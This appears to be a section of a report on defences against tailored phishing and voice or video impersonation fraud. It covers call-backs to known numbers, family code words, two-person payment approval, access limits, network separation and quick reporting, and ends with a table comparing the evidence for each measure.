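The usual advice is to confirm requests for payments or sensitive information through a separately known channel. For example, an employee who receives new bank details from a supplier would phone the supplier on a number already on file, not one in the message. This can stop an attacker who knows a lot about the supplier but can't answer its phone.

How well verification works depends partly on who chooses the channel. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected that an email about a secret transaction was phishing. A video call then seemed to confirm that the request was genuine, and the employee transferred about $25 million. The criminals had arranged the call and used AI to imitate the employee's colleagues. Calling a colleague's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud.

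People already use the channel a message arrives through to judge whether it is genuine. In *Engineered Persuasion*, 58 of the 62 comments about the channel gave it as a reason to doubt the message. Some participants said a real request would have come by phone or through Microsoft Teams. An organisation can strengthen this instinct by always making certain requests through the same channel. But these were survey comments, and no trial seems to have measured how much call-backs reduce fraud.

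Families can agree on a code word to use if a relative phones in apparent trouble and asks for money. The FBI has recommended this since 2024, partly because AI can imitate voices. The word shouldn't be a pet's name or anything else that appears in the family's posts. Evidence that this works is limited to individual cases. Bloomberg reported that in 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone imitating the chief executive's voice. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. A code word works similarly, but a frightened person has to remember it, perhaps years after the family chose it.

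Businesses can also require two people to approve large payments or changes to bank details. Suppose each approver would miss a false invoice 20% of the time. If they check independently, both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second person trusts the first without checking, the figure stays at 20%. Banks can enforce a second approval on business accounts but can't ensure that the second person checks carefully. Two-person approval is a long-established defence against fraud by employees, but there also seem to be no trials of its effect on tailored phishing.

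### Limiting the damage of one mistake

Since someone will eventually click, organisations also need to limit what an attacker can do next. They can, for example, give each account access only to what its owner needs. At Odido, where the hacker used one support agent's login, a daily limit on how many customer records an agent could open might have made the breach far smaller.

Network separation limits the spread of malicious software. If a laptop in the marketing department can't connect to the payroll system or the backups, software that infects the laptop can't easily reach them either. Both measures work the same way whether the email is crude or perfectly tailored.

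Quick reporting lets a security team lock the affected account, end its open sessions and remove copies of the email from other inboxes. In Rozema and Davis's trial, half of the people who reported an email did so within 21 minutes. For 9 of the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click. The head start was typically about 30 minutes, so a security team would have to act fast or automate its response.

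Tailoring makes reporting less useful. About 9.6% of people in that trial reported their email. At that rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one person reports a message sent to ten people, compared with 9.6% for a message sent to only one. A report of a tailored email can still protect others if the security team searches for messages from the same sender or domain. People may also be less inclined to report tailored emails. In *Engineered Persuasion*, participants who didn't intend to click became more likely to delete an email, and less likely to report it, as it became more personal.

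Whether employees report phishing also depends on how their organisation treats mistakes. CREST (2026), a UK centre for security research, recommends brief feedback after an employee clicks a phishing link. It advises caution with compulsory lessons and punishment because both can harm employees' wellbeing. Employees who expect punishment may also hide a click, which delays the security team's response.

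### How the measures compare

Tailored phishing is most likely to defeat measures that rely on someone noticing that a message is wrong. Following a rule to confirm every change of bank details is easier, because people only have to recognise the type of request and confirm it, even when the message seems genuine.

| Measure | What the user must notice | Who does most of the work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
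| Training | That the message is suspicious | All staff, repeatedly | Large randomised trials, showing little or no benefit |
| Passkeys and hardware keys | Nothing, if weaker logins are off | IT staff, and users during set-up | Clear technical reason and consistent company reports, but no randomised trials |
| Call-back to a known number | That the request involves money or sensitive information | The person who receives the request | Individual cases and survey comments |
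| Family code word | That a caller wants money or help urgently | The family | Individual cases |
| Two-person approval | Nothing for the first person, but the second must check | Finance staff | Long use against fraud in general, no trials on tailored phishing |
| Restricted access and network separation | Nothing | IT staff | Sound technical reasons, no trials on tailored phishing |
| Quick reporting | That the message is suspicious, or that they have made a mistake | Staff and the security team | Measured response times, but little evidence on tailored emails |
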